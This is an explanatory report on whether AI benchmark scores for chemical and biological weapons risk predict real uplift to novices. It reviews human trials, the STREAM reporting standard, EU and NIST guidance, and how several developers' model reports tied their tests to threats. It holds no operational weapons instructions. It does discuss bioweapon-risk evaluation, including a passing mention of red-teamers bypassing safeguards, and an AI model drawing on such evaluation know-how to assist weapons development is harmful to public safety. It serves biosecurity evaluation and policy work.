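In the same trial, experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in 69% of the chemical cases and 68% of the radiological ones, but only the radiological plans showed confirmed uplift. A test of instruction quality alone would have suggested about the same risk in both subjects. Gupta and colleagues conclude that expert-level instruction is now a baseline capability of models and does not identify where they add risk.

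The study's negative result for biology also has limits. Its standard was strict, and with 49 people planning from scratch with the model and 90 without it, the study could have missed a modest effect. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the probabilities are experts' guesses. The result covers only one unnamed model, and it does not contradict Anthropic's because the two trials differed in model, participants, task and grading. If both studies had reported their models' scores on the same benchmarks, readers could at least have checked whether the higher-scoring model helped more.

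### Can novices obtain the scores that models get?

A benchmark tests the model alone, but a novice using the model has to ask the questions and decide which answers to believe. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects scores by giving the tasks in eight biology benchmarks to people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Participants used either the internet alone or the internet and several models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

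The models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On VCT, the average rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the virologists' average. On the part of ABC-Bench that involves designing pieces of DNA, it rose from 16.7% to 77.8%.

Still, novices using AI often did worse than a model alone. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, they scored 25.3%, while the best model alone scored 49.2%. More than 80% of novices with AI access tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when models disagreed. Novices who cannot tell which answer is right will sometimes reject it. Refusals do not seem to explain the gap, since about 90% of participants gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards.

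The models did not help on a long virology task for which the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper. Participants with only the internet scored 58.2%, and those with AI scored 53.4%. The researchers suspect that the paper already provided much of the information a model would have given. This explanation is tentative because errors in the instructions and some refusals also affected the task. If it is right, a model's score on such a task will overstate how much the model helps anyone who already has the right document.

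Ten people without science backgrounds completed all the question-and-answer tests, switching between conditions, and another 47 with science and programming backgrounds did the longer tasks. The results for VCT and similar tests therefore reflect the habits of very few people. The trial also measured only benchmark scores, so it shows that novices can extract part of a model's ability but not that the answers would help them make anything.

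### Trials in the laboratory

The first laboratory trials were too small to show whether benchmark scores predict real-world help. In 2024, Anthropic had eight people carry out fairly basic procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude provided no observed uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, which left it little room to help. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many believe. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a marker protein. The pilot's premise was that a lack of skill stops untrained people more often than a lack of knowledge does.

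The largest trial took place from June to August 2025 at Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI and biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Their only instruction was safety training and an introduction to language models.

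The tasks imitated the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group they came from.

Expectations were high, and METR (2026) notes that models had begun to outperform experts on biology benchmarks earlier that year. Hong and colleagues had chosen the models partly for their scores on VCT, ProtocolQA and a test of DNA assembly. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 47 biosecurity and virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table compares expected and actual success rates on the core tasks.

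| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

Under the forecast, about 21 people with AI would have finished, but only four did. For the models of mid-2025, it was clearly wrong to take the benchmark scores as a sign that novices would soon manage this work.

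The trial is much less informative about the relative benefit. The forecasters expected AI to make success 2.25 times as likely. The observed ratio was 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecast. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial could have missed a substantial benefit.

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. If AI had raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have missed it almost two times in three. Someone who had considered such a doubling and no effect equally likely should lower their probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40% after learning only that the result was not significant. The actual counts, five and four, lower it to about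 30%, which is a reason to doubt a doubling but not to rule it out.

People with AI did better on other measures in the trial. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). People with AI were also more likely to reach nearly every intermediate step the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls this pattern "a positive trend". That description is fair, although the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

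AI helped most clearly with a task that most people could complete without it, so it did little to help them complete the full sequence. This result is expected when a model helps mainly with steps that are not bottlenecks.

Zhang and colleagues' trial is a useful comparison because it also tested novices with models from 2025 against novices with only the internet. Participants with AI were about 3.5 times as accurate, with a confidence interval of very roughly 2.4 to 5.3 after conversion to the same scale. The estimate of 1.42 for laboratory tasks is well below that, although the two ranges overlap slightly. The age of the models cannot explain the difference. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, likewise suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

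### Why did good scores not lead to good results?

Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may overstate a model's value to novices because experts write the questions, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. In the trial, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image to a model, although VCT includes images. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Participants who used the models more did not do better in the one task where the researchers could check this.

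Some of the failures came from the models themselves. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports on SecureBio and RAND's analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks. The analysis looked at the DNA-assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method on a computer before doing anything by hand. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 77 people with AI as choosing correctly, because the materials they requested included the right pieces. Only 12 of the 77 completed the task, so manual skill looked like the main obstacle.

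The notebooks suggest otherwise, because many people had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable design and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task. This estimate is optimistic, since the 29 may have been more capable than the rest, and the task is only one part of the sequence. But it suggests that better advice could have roughly doubled the number of successes without any improvement in manual skill.

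The finding weakens the argument that text-based advice cannot matter much in a laboratory. It does not fully explain why the two groups did equally well, because people with only the internet completed this task at least as often as those with AI. Researchers would also need to know how often the internet group chose workable designs.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and are better at answering poorly written questions. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. Their analysis is close to what SecureBio means by a correlate of uplift, because they identified a point where bad advice stopped people and checked whether newer models give better advice there. It is still a prediction that novices would follow the better advice and succeed.

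A null result goes out of date faster than a positive one. If a trial shows that a model substantially helps people, a more capable successor will probably help at least as much, but a successor to a model that showed no benefit may still provide one. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running trials every six months to validate benchmarks. It identifies a shortage of skilled people, especially to manage operations, as a bigger barrier to these trials than money.

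### How strong is the link at each kind of step?

The evidence differs too much between steps to support a single answer.

| Kind of step | Main evidence from people | Do high scores predict help? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning on paper | Uplift in Anthropic's trials, none confirmed in biology or chemistry by Gupta and colleagues | Sometimes, but good instruction can leave plans no better |
| Design and analysis on a computer | Large gains on benchmark tasks in Zhang and colleagues' trial | Yes for well-defined problems, less reliably in real projects |
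| Hands-on laboratory work | Modest and uncertain gains in Hong and colleagues' trial | Scores overstated the help from models of mid-2025 |
| Obtaining materials, producing in quantity and release | Experts' ratings of written plans | Unknown |

The evidence that benchmark scores predict real-world help is strongest for computer work, but even there benchmarks don't test whether users know what to ask. Models of the same generation helped participants design DNA in Zhang and colleagues' trial but led many people to unworkable designs in Active Site's. The tasks were different, and the participants in Zhang and colleagues' trial knew how to program. They were also given a complete problem, whereas Active Site's participants, who worked in a laboratory, had to work out what to ask. A high score on such a benchmark is good evidence that the model can help someone who describes the problem properly.

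For hands-on work, the trial gives reason to discount high scores from the models it tested, but it doesn't show how much to discount scores from newer ones. Applying the 2025 result to a current model assumes that neither the models' advice nor people's skill in using them has improved since then. SecureBio and RAND have already found evidence that the advice has improved.

There is no such evidence for later steps. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, so its trial could not test whether AI helps anyone obtain them, and its tasks stopped well short of large-scale production or release. For chemical weapons, the planning trial by Gupta and colleagues is the only large comparison here, and it cannot show whether a novice with AI assistance could carry out any step. A high benchmark score gives no measured basis for estimating how much AI would help with that work, but the lack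 of a trial is no reason to assume that AI would not help.

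## What should a report say about the link?

Because high scores are better evidence at some steps than at others, a developer who publishes a score has to explain which threat it concerns. STREAM provides the fullest description of what that explanation should contain. It is a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025. Official texts in the EU and the United States are less detailed about individual tests but in some respects require more information about the threat.

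STREAM began as a checklist that Luca Righetti, one of its eight authors, had written for analyzing companies' test reports. The three lead authors each separately added shortcomings they had noticed in recent reports, then merged their drafts. They revised the result after feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Version 1 was still current in October 2025, when *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared companies' releases with the standard, and no later version appears to have followed.

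The standard has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What a reader should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which threat the test informs, what its scores mean, what a question looks like |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions there are, who wrote and checked the answers, who or what graded the model |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version the testers used, with which safeguards, and how they tried to bring out its best performance |
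| Model performance | 3 | The scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the test, or why there is no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What the developer concluded, what would have changed that conclusion, and who disagreed |

For each criterion, a grader gives a report 1 point if it satisfies the criterion, 0.5 if it does so partially and 0 otherwise. Some of the 28 criteria apply only to tests with human graders or only to tests with automated ones, and some depend on whether there is a human baseline. For a test with human graders and a human baseline, 23 criteria apply. A report on such a test could score 0 on threat relevance and still get 20 of 23 points, or 87%, so the total is a poor measure of how well a developer has explained the link. McCaslin and colleagues also set a stricter condition, that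 a report gives outsiders enough detail to scrutinize the test only if it fully satisfies every applicable criterion.

### The three threat-relevance criteria

Each criterion has a minimum, which earns half a point, and further requirements for full credit.

| Criterion | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| What the test measures, and for which threat | The report describes the type of actor, the misuse vector and the AI capability of concern, and a reader can work out which threat model the test belongs to | The developer states which threat model and capability the test covers, briefly justifies it as a measure of them, and notes any major limits on its relevance |
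| What the scores can show | The developer indicates whether a result could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability, or states that the test plays no part in assessing the risk | The developer gives the scores that would count as such evidence, the reason for choosing them and when it chose them, and mentions any departure from the test designer's own interpretation |
| A sample question | The report includes at least one question and one answer, with sensitive parts removed if necessary | The developer states whether the question is typical in difficulty and threat relevance and, if it is not, explains how it differs |

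A report has to meet the whole minimum to get half a point. A developer that justified a test at length but never described the actor would get zero on the first criterion. Meeting the minimum need not take much work, because a developer can describe each threat model once for the whole report and reuse wording from its safety policy.

McCaslin and colleagues wrote example text for every criterion. In the first example, an imaginary developer is concerned about small groups with about $15,000 each, whose members have at most an undergraduate degree in a scientific or technical field, trying to make an agent from the most tightly controlled US category. The developer assumes that specialized laboratory technique is a major barrier for many such groups, so a model that gave PhD-level advice on it in an accessible form would be a concern. The developer presents a virology troubleshooting test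 as a good proxy for such advice because its expert consultants often call troubleshooting a necessary step that requires very specific knowledge. It also notes that the questions do not specifically include pathogens that anyone has used as weapons.

This is much more than most readers could infer from a benchmark's name, but a "necessary" step may not be a bottleneck. The criteria don't require developers to name the step or show that it is a bottleneck. STREAM mentions bottlenecks only in its fill-in template, as an example of a justification a developer might give. Readers of a fully compliant entry might therefore be unable to tell whether the model helps with the steps where attempts usually fail.

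The example text for the second criterion is the 60% rule-out score discussed earlier, which the imaginary developer registered with an outside party before testing. The standard itself requires only that a developer disclose when it set the threshold, so one that admits choosing it after seeing the results still gets full credit. The disclosure lets readers discount a threshold that was set late.

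A test gets the full point, with no further justification, if the developer states that it is unimportant to the safety assessment. Without this exemption, developers might invent thresholds for tests that cannot support them. But a developer could also use the exemption to avoid committing to any threshold, by calling every test minor. Two of the criteria on interpreting results make that harder, because the developer has to explain how much each evaluation contributed to its conclusion and what evidence would have changed that conclusion.

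The model text for these two criteria shows what a good answer might look like. The imaginary developer ranks its evidence, with an uplift study first and WMDP merely "supporting" because of its multiple-choice format and academic style. It also shared a rule in advance with the British and American government testing bodies. Under the rule, it would move the model to a higher risk tier if at least three of these five conditions held:

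- the model beat the average human expert on two or more benchmarks;
- novices using it did at least 30 percentage points better;
- red-teamers got past the safeguards at least 40% of the time;
- internal tests showed a major increase in threat in at least four scenarios;
- more than half of an expert panel thought the model needed stronger safeguards.

Benchmarks are only one of five conditions, so perfect scores alone would not raise the tier. The developer has still committed itself in advance, though STREAM lets a developer depart from a registered interpretation if new considerations come up and the developer acknowledges the change.

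For the third criterion, the model text includes a question with sensitive details blacked out. The developer states roughly how many words it removed from the answer and places the question at the 54th percentile of difficulty. Even a redacted question gives readers a sense of how hard the task is and how closely it resembles practical work.

### Improving a weak entry

Suppose that a company uses an invented benchmark called LabFix, which has 120 short-answer questions about why routine laboratory procedures failed. Its model report contains this entry:

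> LabFix covers advanced biology relevant to biological risk. The model scored 71%, compared with 64% for its predecessor. This is within acceptable limits.

The entry gets zero on all three criteria. Readers do not learn who might benefit from the model's ability, what makes a score acceptable or what the questions are like. The company can begin by describing a threat model near the start of the report:

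> The novice threat model concerns one to three people with at most an undergraduate science degree who want to produce a known biological agent. An AI model could help them by diagnosing failures in practical work that they cannot diagnose themselves.

That is enough for half a point if the context makes it clear that LabFix belongs to this threat model. For the other half, the company adds to the entry itself:

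> LabFix informs the novice threat model. It measures whether the AI model can find the cause of a failed laboratory procedure from a written description. Of the 14 laboratory instructors the company consulted, 11 said beginners most often give up after an unexplained failure. Experienced technicians wrote the descriptions, so they may include details that a beginner would miss. The company did not test whether beginners could act on the answers.

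The instructors' opinion gives the reader a reason to think the test concerns a bottleneck. The original entry was not specific enough to dispute, but a skeptic can now ask who the instructors were, or whether students give up for the same reasons a determined attacker would.

On the second criterion, the company writes:

> A low score on LabFix would be strong evidence that the model lacks this capability, but a high score would be only weak evidence that it has it. Before testing the model, the company set a rule-out threshold of 45%, the average score of 40 science undergraduates using a search engine, because a model that scores below them could teach them little. This model scored 71%, so LabFix does not rule out the capability.

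Readers now know that the test provided no reassurance, although the phrase "within acceptable limits" suggested it did. They can also see that the previous model, at 64%, was already above the threshold, so the seven-point gain doesn't change what LabFix can rule out.

The last addition is a sample:

> One question describes a student who stirred baker's yeast into sugar water to check that the yeast was alive and saw no foam after an hour. The water had come straight from a kettle. The model answered that the heat had probably killed the yeast, and suggested repeating the test with lukewarm water and yeast from the same packet. This question is easier than most LabFix questions, which typically involve a longer procedure with several possible causes, and 88% of the undergraduates answered it correctly.

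An unusually easy question is acceptable here because the company explains how it differs from the rest. The sample also illustrates the earlier caveat about the descriptions, because it mentions the kettle, which nearly gives away the answer, whereas a beginner asking for help might never think to mention it. If most questions contain such a clue, a high score is even weaker evidence than the entry suggests.

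The finished entry takes up less than a page. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote their own examples, they also found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. They did not want the standard to add much work for a company that had already run a rigorous evaluation. A company that had never consulted anyone about bottlenecks or tested any undergraduates would have to write a much weaker entry to be honest, and writing it might prompt the company to do the missing work.

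### Does the standard reward form over substance?

STREAM's scope rules determine what a high grade means. One rule requires all the information to be in a single document. If a benchmark's human baseline is described in the paper that introduced it but not in the model report, the report gets no credit for it. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have the evidence clearly compiled in one place, so that important details don't get lost between sources. The rule leads to some repetition, but it helps most when a company has altered a test, as OpenAI did with ProtocolQA, because the original paper then describes a different test from the one the company ran.

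Version 1 also covers only benchmarks. For uplift studies, McCaslin and colleagues give provisional advice based on interviews with people who had run them. They want evaluators to disclose how they chose the task and participants, what training in AI tools the participants received, and what the study was too small to show. Many interviewees considered written planning exercises highly dubious proxies for a real pathway, which is a reason for caution about the planning trials by Anthropic and by Gupta and colleagues.

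STREAM's most contentious rule is that it grades only the reporting. A report on badly flawed tests can get full marks, as long as it contains enough information for outsiders to find the flaws. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the grades to judge whether a model is safe.

A critic could object that these criteria reward clear reporting even when the test is poor. Suppose the company replaces LabFix with a quiz on garden plants. It names the novice threat model and justifies the quiz as a measure of general biological knowledge. It admits that this is only indirectly connected to practical work, gives a threshold it set beforehand, and prints a typical question. A grader who followed the criteria literally could award all three points. A rival that ran an excellent test of practical troubleshooting but published only the score would get none, so the grades would mislead anyone who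 used them to decide which company to trust.

But a biologist who read about the plant quiz would dismiss it, because the company has published everything needed to do so. The rival's work may be excellent, but readers cannot check. Grading the quality of tests would also require graders to decide how well each one represents a threat, and experts often disagree about that. McCaslin and colleagues wanted independent reviewers to reach similar conclusions in most cases. To check this, they had five people grade two recent model reports using a nearly final version of the standard, and then clarified its wording.

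They also tried to prevent empty compliance by asking concrete questions, such as what experience the question-writers had and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. A broader question about how a company developed its test would invite a vague answer. This approach works well for facts that a company either discloses or does not, but less well for the justification of a test, where the criterion requires only a brief one. A stock sentence about biological knowledge might earn as much credit as the instructors' evidence in the LabFix entry.

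The objection is therefore strongest against the part of the standard that matters most for threat relevance. STREAM could address much of the objection without grading quality by adding a few concrete questions. Graders could check whether the developer states which step the test represents, who judged that step to be a bottleneck, and what the actor is supposed to lack. These questions have factual answers, and a company that reported a plant quiz would struggle to provide them.

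The defense also assumes that somebody qualified reads the entry. If journalists or officials look only at the grade, a poor test with a thorough description will do well. The entry is far more useful to a regulator with its own biologists.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) and draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) cover some of the same ground as STREAM.

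| | STREAM | EU Code of Practice | NIST draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Researchers' proposal | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Voluntary guidance, still a draft |
| Main readers | The public | The EU's AI Office | The public, with more detail for other companies |
| Description of the threat | Actor, misuse vector, AI capability | Risk scenarios, with estimates of probability and severity | Actor, chain of tasks, relevance of the model to each task, resulting harm |
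| Link from test to threat | Brief justification for each test | Tests must suit the risk | Analysis relating tasks, capabilities and risks |
| Meaning of scores | Thresholds, and when the developer set them | Measurable risk tiers, with a safety margin | Cheap tests can indicate that a capability is absent, and costlier ones follow if they do not |
| Samples | One question and answer per test | At least five random samples per relevant test | A representative subset of the data for each test |

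Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, although they may do so in other ways. The Code's safety chapter applies to providers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed this would mean about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement.

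Under the Code, a company develops scenarios for each risk and runs evaluations suited to the model and the risk. It then uses the scenarios to model how the harm could come about, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. STREAM has no equivalent of that last stage. The estimate can be as loose as "moderate", but the company still has to say how likely the harm is, which it could avoid doing if it reported only a benchmark score.

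The company must also define measurable risk tiers in terms of what models can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must leave a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation. The framework containing these tiers must be final at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. This deadline offers some protection against a company moving a tier to fit an unfavorable result, but it is weaker than registering a threshold before a test, because much of the testing may be over by then and the tiers need not specify a score on any particular benchmark.

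Before release, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report with all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk. The report must describe the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and compare the scores with human baselines where these apply. The company must also justify its view that the risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, much as STREAM requires a developer to explain what would have changed its conclusion. The required contents do not include a reason for treating each test as a measure of a particular scenario, though officials may be able to infer one from the risk modeling.

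The Code is stricter about samples. STREAM accepts one question chosen by the developer, while the Code requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. If 30% of a test's questions cover techniques that an attacker would not need, as in the standard's own example, five random questions have about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of including at least one of them. A developer who picks a single question can always avoid them. However, the Code's samples go to the AI Office, so they do not by themselves help outside readers.

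The Code also lets a company refer to reports it has already sent to the AI Office, whereas a report gets no credit under STREAM for information kept elsewhere. Each rule suits its readers, because the AI Office has the earlier documents on file, while a member of the public would have to find them and check whether they still applied.

### NIST's guidance

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute, comes closest to requiring developers to name the step. It is a second draft, published in January 2025, and its consultation closed that March. Digital Policy Alert's page tracking the document, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, lists no final version. NIST has since released another draft, on automated benchmarks in general, which was open for comment until March 31, 2026.

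The institute recommends that developers write a "threat profile" before they train a model. The profile identifies the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, how the model's capabilities bear on each task, and the harm. After testing, the developer documents which tests it used for each profile and analyzes how the tests, capabilities and risks relate, including the uncertainties. The draft also recommends that developers publish transparency reports and, where appropriate, share at least this much detail with other companies.

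Canada's industry department, ISED, takes a similar position on all evaluations. The first recommendation in its *What information should AI evaluators share?* is to state what an evaluation is for and which uses it should inform. Following this recommendation would improve the original LabFix entry, but would still fall well short of providing a chain of tasks.

The NIST draft also distinguishes five ways in which a test can relate to the misuse task. They support different conclusions.

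| Relation | What the test involves | What a result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Close match | Essentially the same task as the attacker's, where evaluators can run it safely | The most direct conclusions about risk |
| Safe proxy | A less dangerous version that needs the same capabilities | Similar conclusions, if the capabilities really are the same |
| Subtask | One part of a longer task | A weak result suggests that the model would do badly at the whole task |
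| Similar capabilities | A task that experts think uses similar skills | Depends on the similarity, and a distant match is useful only where large errors are acceptable |
| Simpler task | A task that experts are confident is easier than the misuse | A weak result is evidence that the model poses no significant risk |

STREAM has no such classification, and adding one to an entry would take a single phrase. It would also reveal arguments that do not fit the test. LabFix's rule-out threshold depends on the claim that any model able to coach a novice through failed laboratory work would also do well on LabFix. That makes LabFix a simpler task, and the company should defend it as one, although it might be inclined to make the weaker claim that LabFix tests similar capabilities. According to the draft's appendix on chemical and biological misuse, simpler tasks are often of limited use because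 the best models already match human experts on them. This concern applies to the company's model, which scored 71% against a threshold of 45%.

A model working alone fails at a whole task if it fails at any necessary part. But a person using the model may be able to do that part without help, in which case the model's weakness there matters little. Because the importance of a weak subtask score depends on the actor, a developer should cite the score only together with the threat profile it applies to.

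A company that followed the draft's advice on the chain of tasks would add two more sentences to the LabFix entry:

> In the Frontier Model Forum's list of steps, LabFix relates to the build step. None of the company's benchmarks covers acquisition or release.

The second sentence might be the most useful in the entry, because without it readers could take a set of good results as covering the whole pathway. The company would get no extra credit for it under STREAM, because the threat-relevance criteria apply to one test at a time. A developer could satisfy them for ten tests of the same step without mentioning that it had tested no other steps.

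## How well did developers' reports explain the link when checked against the standard?

In October 2025, Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti applied STREAM to three model reports published before the standard existed. Their paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, covers OpenAI's report on o3 (April 2025), Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 (May) and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro (June). None of the reports included a sample question from any chemical or biological benchmark, so they all failed one of the three threat-relevance criteria outright.

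These were among the most detailed reports of their time. Reed and colleagues considered only companies that had publicly committed to testing for chemical and biological risks, and only reports with enough information to compare with the standard. Some other developers had written too little about these tests or had published no report on their flagship model. The results therefore describe the industry's better reporting.

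For most of the tests, two of the three researchers graded the report independently, noting the passages that supported each judgment and briefly explaining it. All three then met to settle disagreements, by consensus where possible and by majority vote in a few cases. The Gemini report had only one initial grader because time was short. The researchers also sent their grades to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing the grades.

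All three graders had helped write STREAM, so they knew what each criterion was meant to check. Someone new to the standard might have graded differently. The graders accept that reasonable people using the same rubric could disagree with some of their grades.

### Which criteria the reports met

Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and seven were met by none. Eight of the 16 were fully met in at least one entry. A report that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would therefore score 12 out of 23, from eight full points and eight half points. Most entries met far fewer criteria than this combined report would.

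| Report | Entry | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Parts of LAB-Bench (its best entry) | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | VCT and WMDP (its joint best entries) | 5 of 19 (26%) |

The two o3 entries show why these counts are a poor guide to threat relevance. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, the long-form questions cover five stages of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. This connects them much more directly to a misuse pathway than ProtocolQA, which covers common published laboratory procedures. But OpenAI documented ProtocolQA better. It gave the number of questions, explained how it had changed them, and compared the models with 19 scientists.

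The long-form entry has no human comparison. OpenAI notes that versions of o3 and o4-mini trained not to refuse scored above 20% at every stage, and that the test was "reaching saturation". OpenAI doesn't explain why 20% is significant, and most readers would consider it a low score.

The seven unmet criteria include sample questions, a full account of how testers elicited the model's best performance, and a statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. OpenAI warns that its results are a lower bound on what the models can do, but without the elicitation details, a reader cannot judge how far above that bound the true capability might be.

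### How the reports connected tests to a threat

OpenAI's summary described the threat by naming two actors, a kind of weapon and a form of help, but OpenAI left readers to connect most of the tests to it. The summary says that o3 and o4-mini could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and that this risk is limited because experts already know a great deal. It also says that several tests showed OpenAI's models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices do the same.

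OpenAI's table describes the capability behind each test in a few words, such as "Wet lab capabilities" for the virology questions. That entry does not indicate whether a high score should raise more concern about experts or novices. OpenAI explains more about the tacit-knowledge questions, which it says "focus on areas where tacit knowledge would be a bottleneck". Readers can at least dispute that claim, although OpenAI does not say who identified the bottlenecks.

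o3's scores were mixed. It beat the average human on the virology questions, fell short of OpenAI's stricter expert baseline of 54% on ProtocolQA, and scored between two expert baselines, 63% and 80%, on the tacit-knowledge questions. Readers could not have inferred OpenAI's "on the cusp" judgment from these results without knowing how OpenAI weighed them.

AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman that tracks companies' safety practices, criticizes OpenAI's phrase in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. It objects that OpenAI doesn't explain how it reached its conclusion, what results would change its mind, or how it thinks the scores translate into uplift. Later in 2025, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having High capability, but the o3 scores had given outsiders little basis for predicting where it would set that threshold.

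Anthropic was more explicit about what its scores meant, because it gave most of its tests a threshold. In the Opus 4 report, the threshold on VCT was the virologists' average score, and Opus 4 reached it. For LAB-Bench, the model had to match people on all four parts that Anthropic used. Opus 4 did so on three but fell well short on interpreting figures, so it stayed below the threshold.

That LAB-Bench entry met more of STREAM's criteria than any other in the Opus 4 report, yet it barely explains the link to a threat. Anthropic chose the four parts as the most relevant to "expert-level biological skill", a phrase that doesn't identify an actor or a step. Requiring success on all four also means that a model can't pass if it reads figures poorly. A person who could read the figures without help, or who didn't need them, might still benefit greatly from that model's other skills.

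According to a summary of the report's weapons section, Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the novice threat and released Opus 4 with its stronger tier of protections, known at the time as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Readers cannot tell from the individual thresholds which combination of results would have led to a different decision. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing an indicative, non-binding set of results that would point to substantially higher risk.

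One of Anthropic's most candid entries covers a test with no real threshold. SecureBio had written "creative biology" questions about the unusual knowledge needed to engineer harmless biological agents. Anthropic considered these weak proxies for developing a novel weapon. It expected that a model with a poor score could not help with such work, but admitted it was unclear how to map scores to the threat model or where to set a pass mark. The test had no human baseline yet, though SecureBio's researchers guessed that experts would score about 10%, which an earlier Claude model had already exceeded.

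Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on this test, against 0.41 for that earlier model, and Anthropic took the similarity as weak evidence against a large gain in capability. It also warned that repeatedly comparing each model with the previous one could hide gradual progress past an important threshold. When testers kept the best of 30 answers to each question, Opus 4 scored 0.81. Anthropic thought the average represented the threat better, because an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. The other entries needed this kind of explanation, which justifies a scoring rule by what the attacker could do.

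Anthropic applied similar reasoning to a set of computational biology tasks. Models sometimes scored very high by recalling or finding published results, but the threat model concerned new analysis. Anthropic said that such scores did not reflect what it was worried about, and it planned to improve the test.

### The private test with 33 questions

The Opus 4 report also includes a private test called "Bioweapons knowledge questions", which Reed and colleagues use to show what readers lose when a report gives no sample. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience wrote its 33 questions. Anthropic says the questions compare models with people on "specific steps of the weaponization pathway", but it doesn't name the steps.

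The entry is otherwise informative. Three groups answered the questions in the summer of 2024: novices with STEM degrees, an intermediate group with degrees in the relevant field, and experts with PhDs in it. Outside experts graded the answers using a rubric for each question. Anthropic used the model's score as a proxy for the score of a novice with AI assistance. It set the threshold at matching or beating the experts on more than 80% of the questions, or at least 27 of the 33.

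Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 questions, while two earlier Claude models each beat them on 18. Anthropic called Opus 4's score well below the threshold of concern, but acknowledged that human grading made the scores unreliable. The threshold is 27 questions on which the model matches the experts, but the reported score includes only those it answered "better than experts". If Anthropic left out ties, the model was closer to the threshold than its score suggests.

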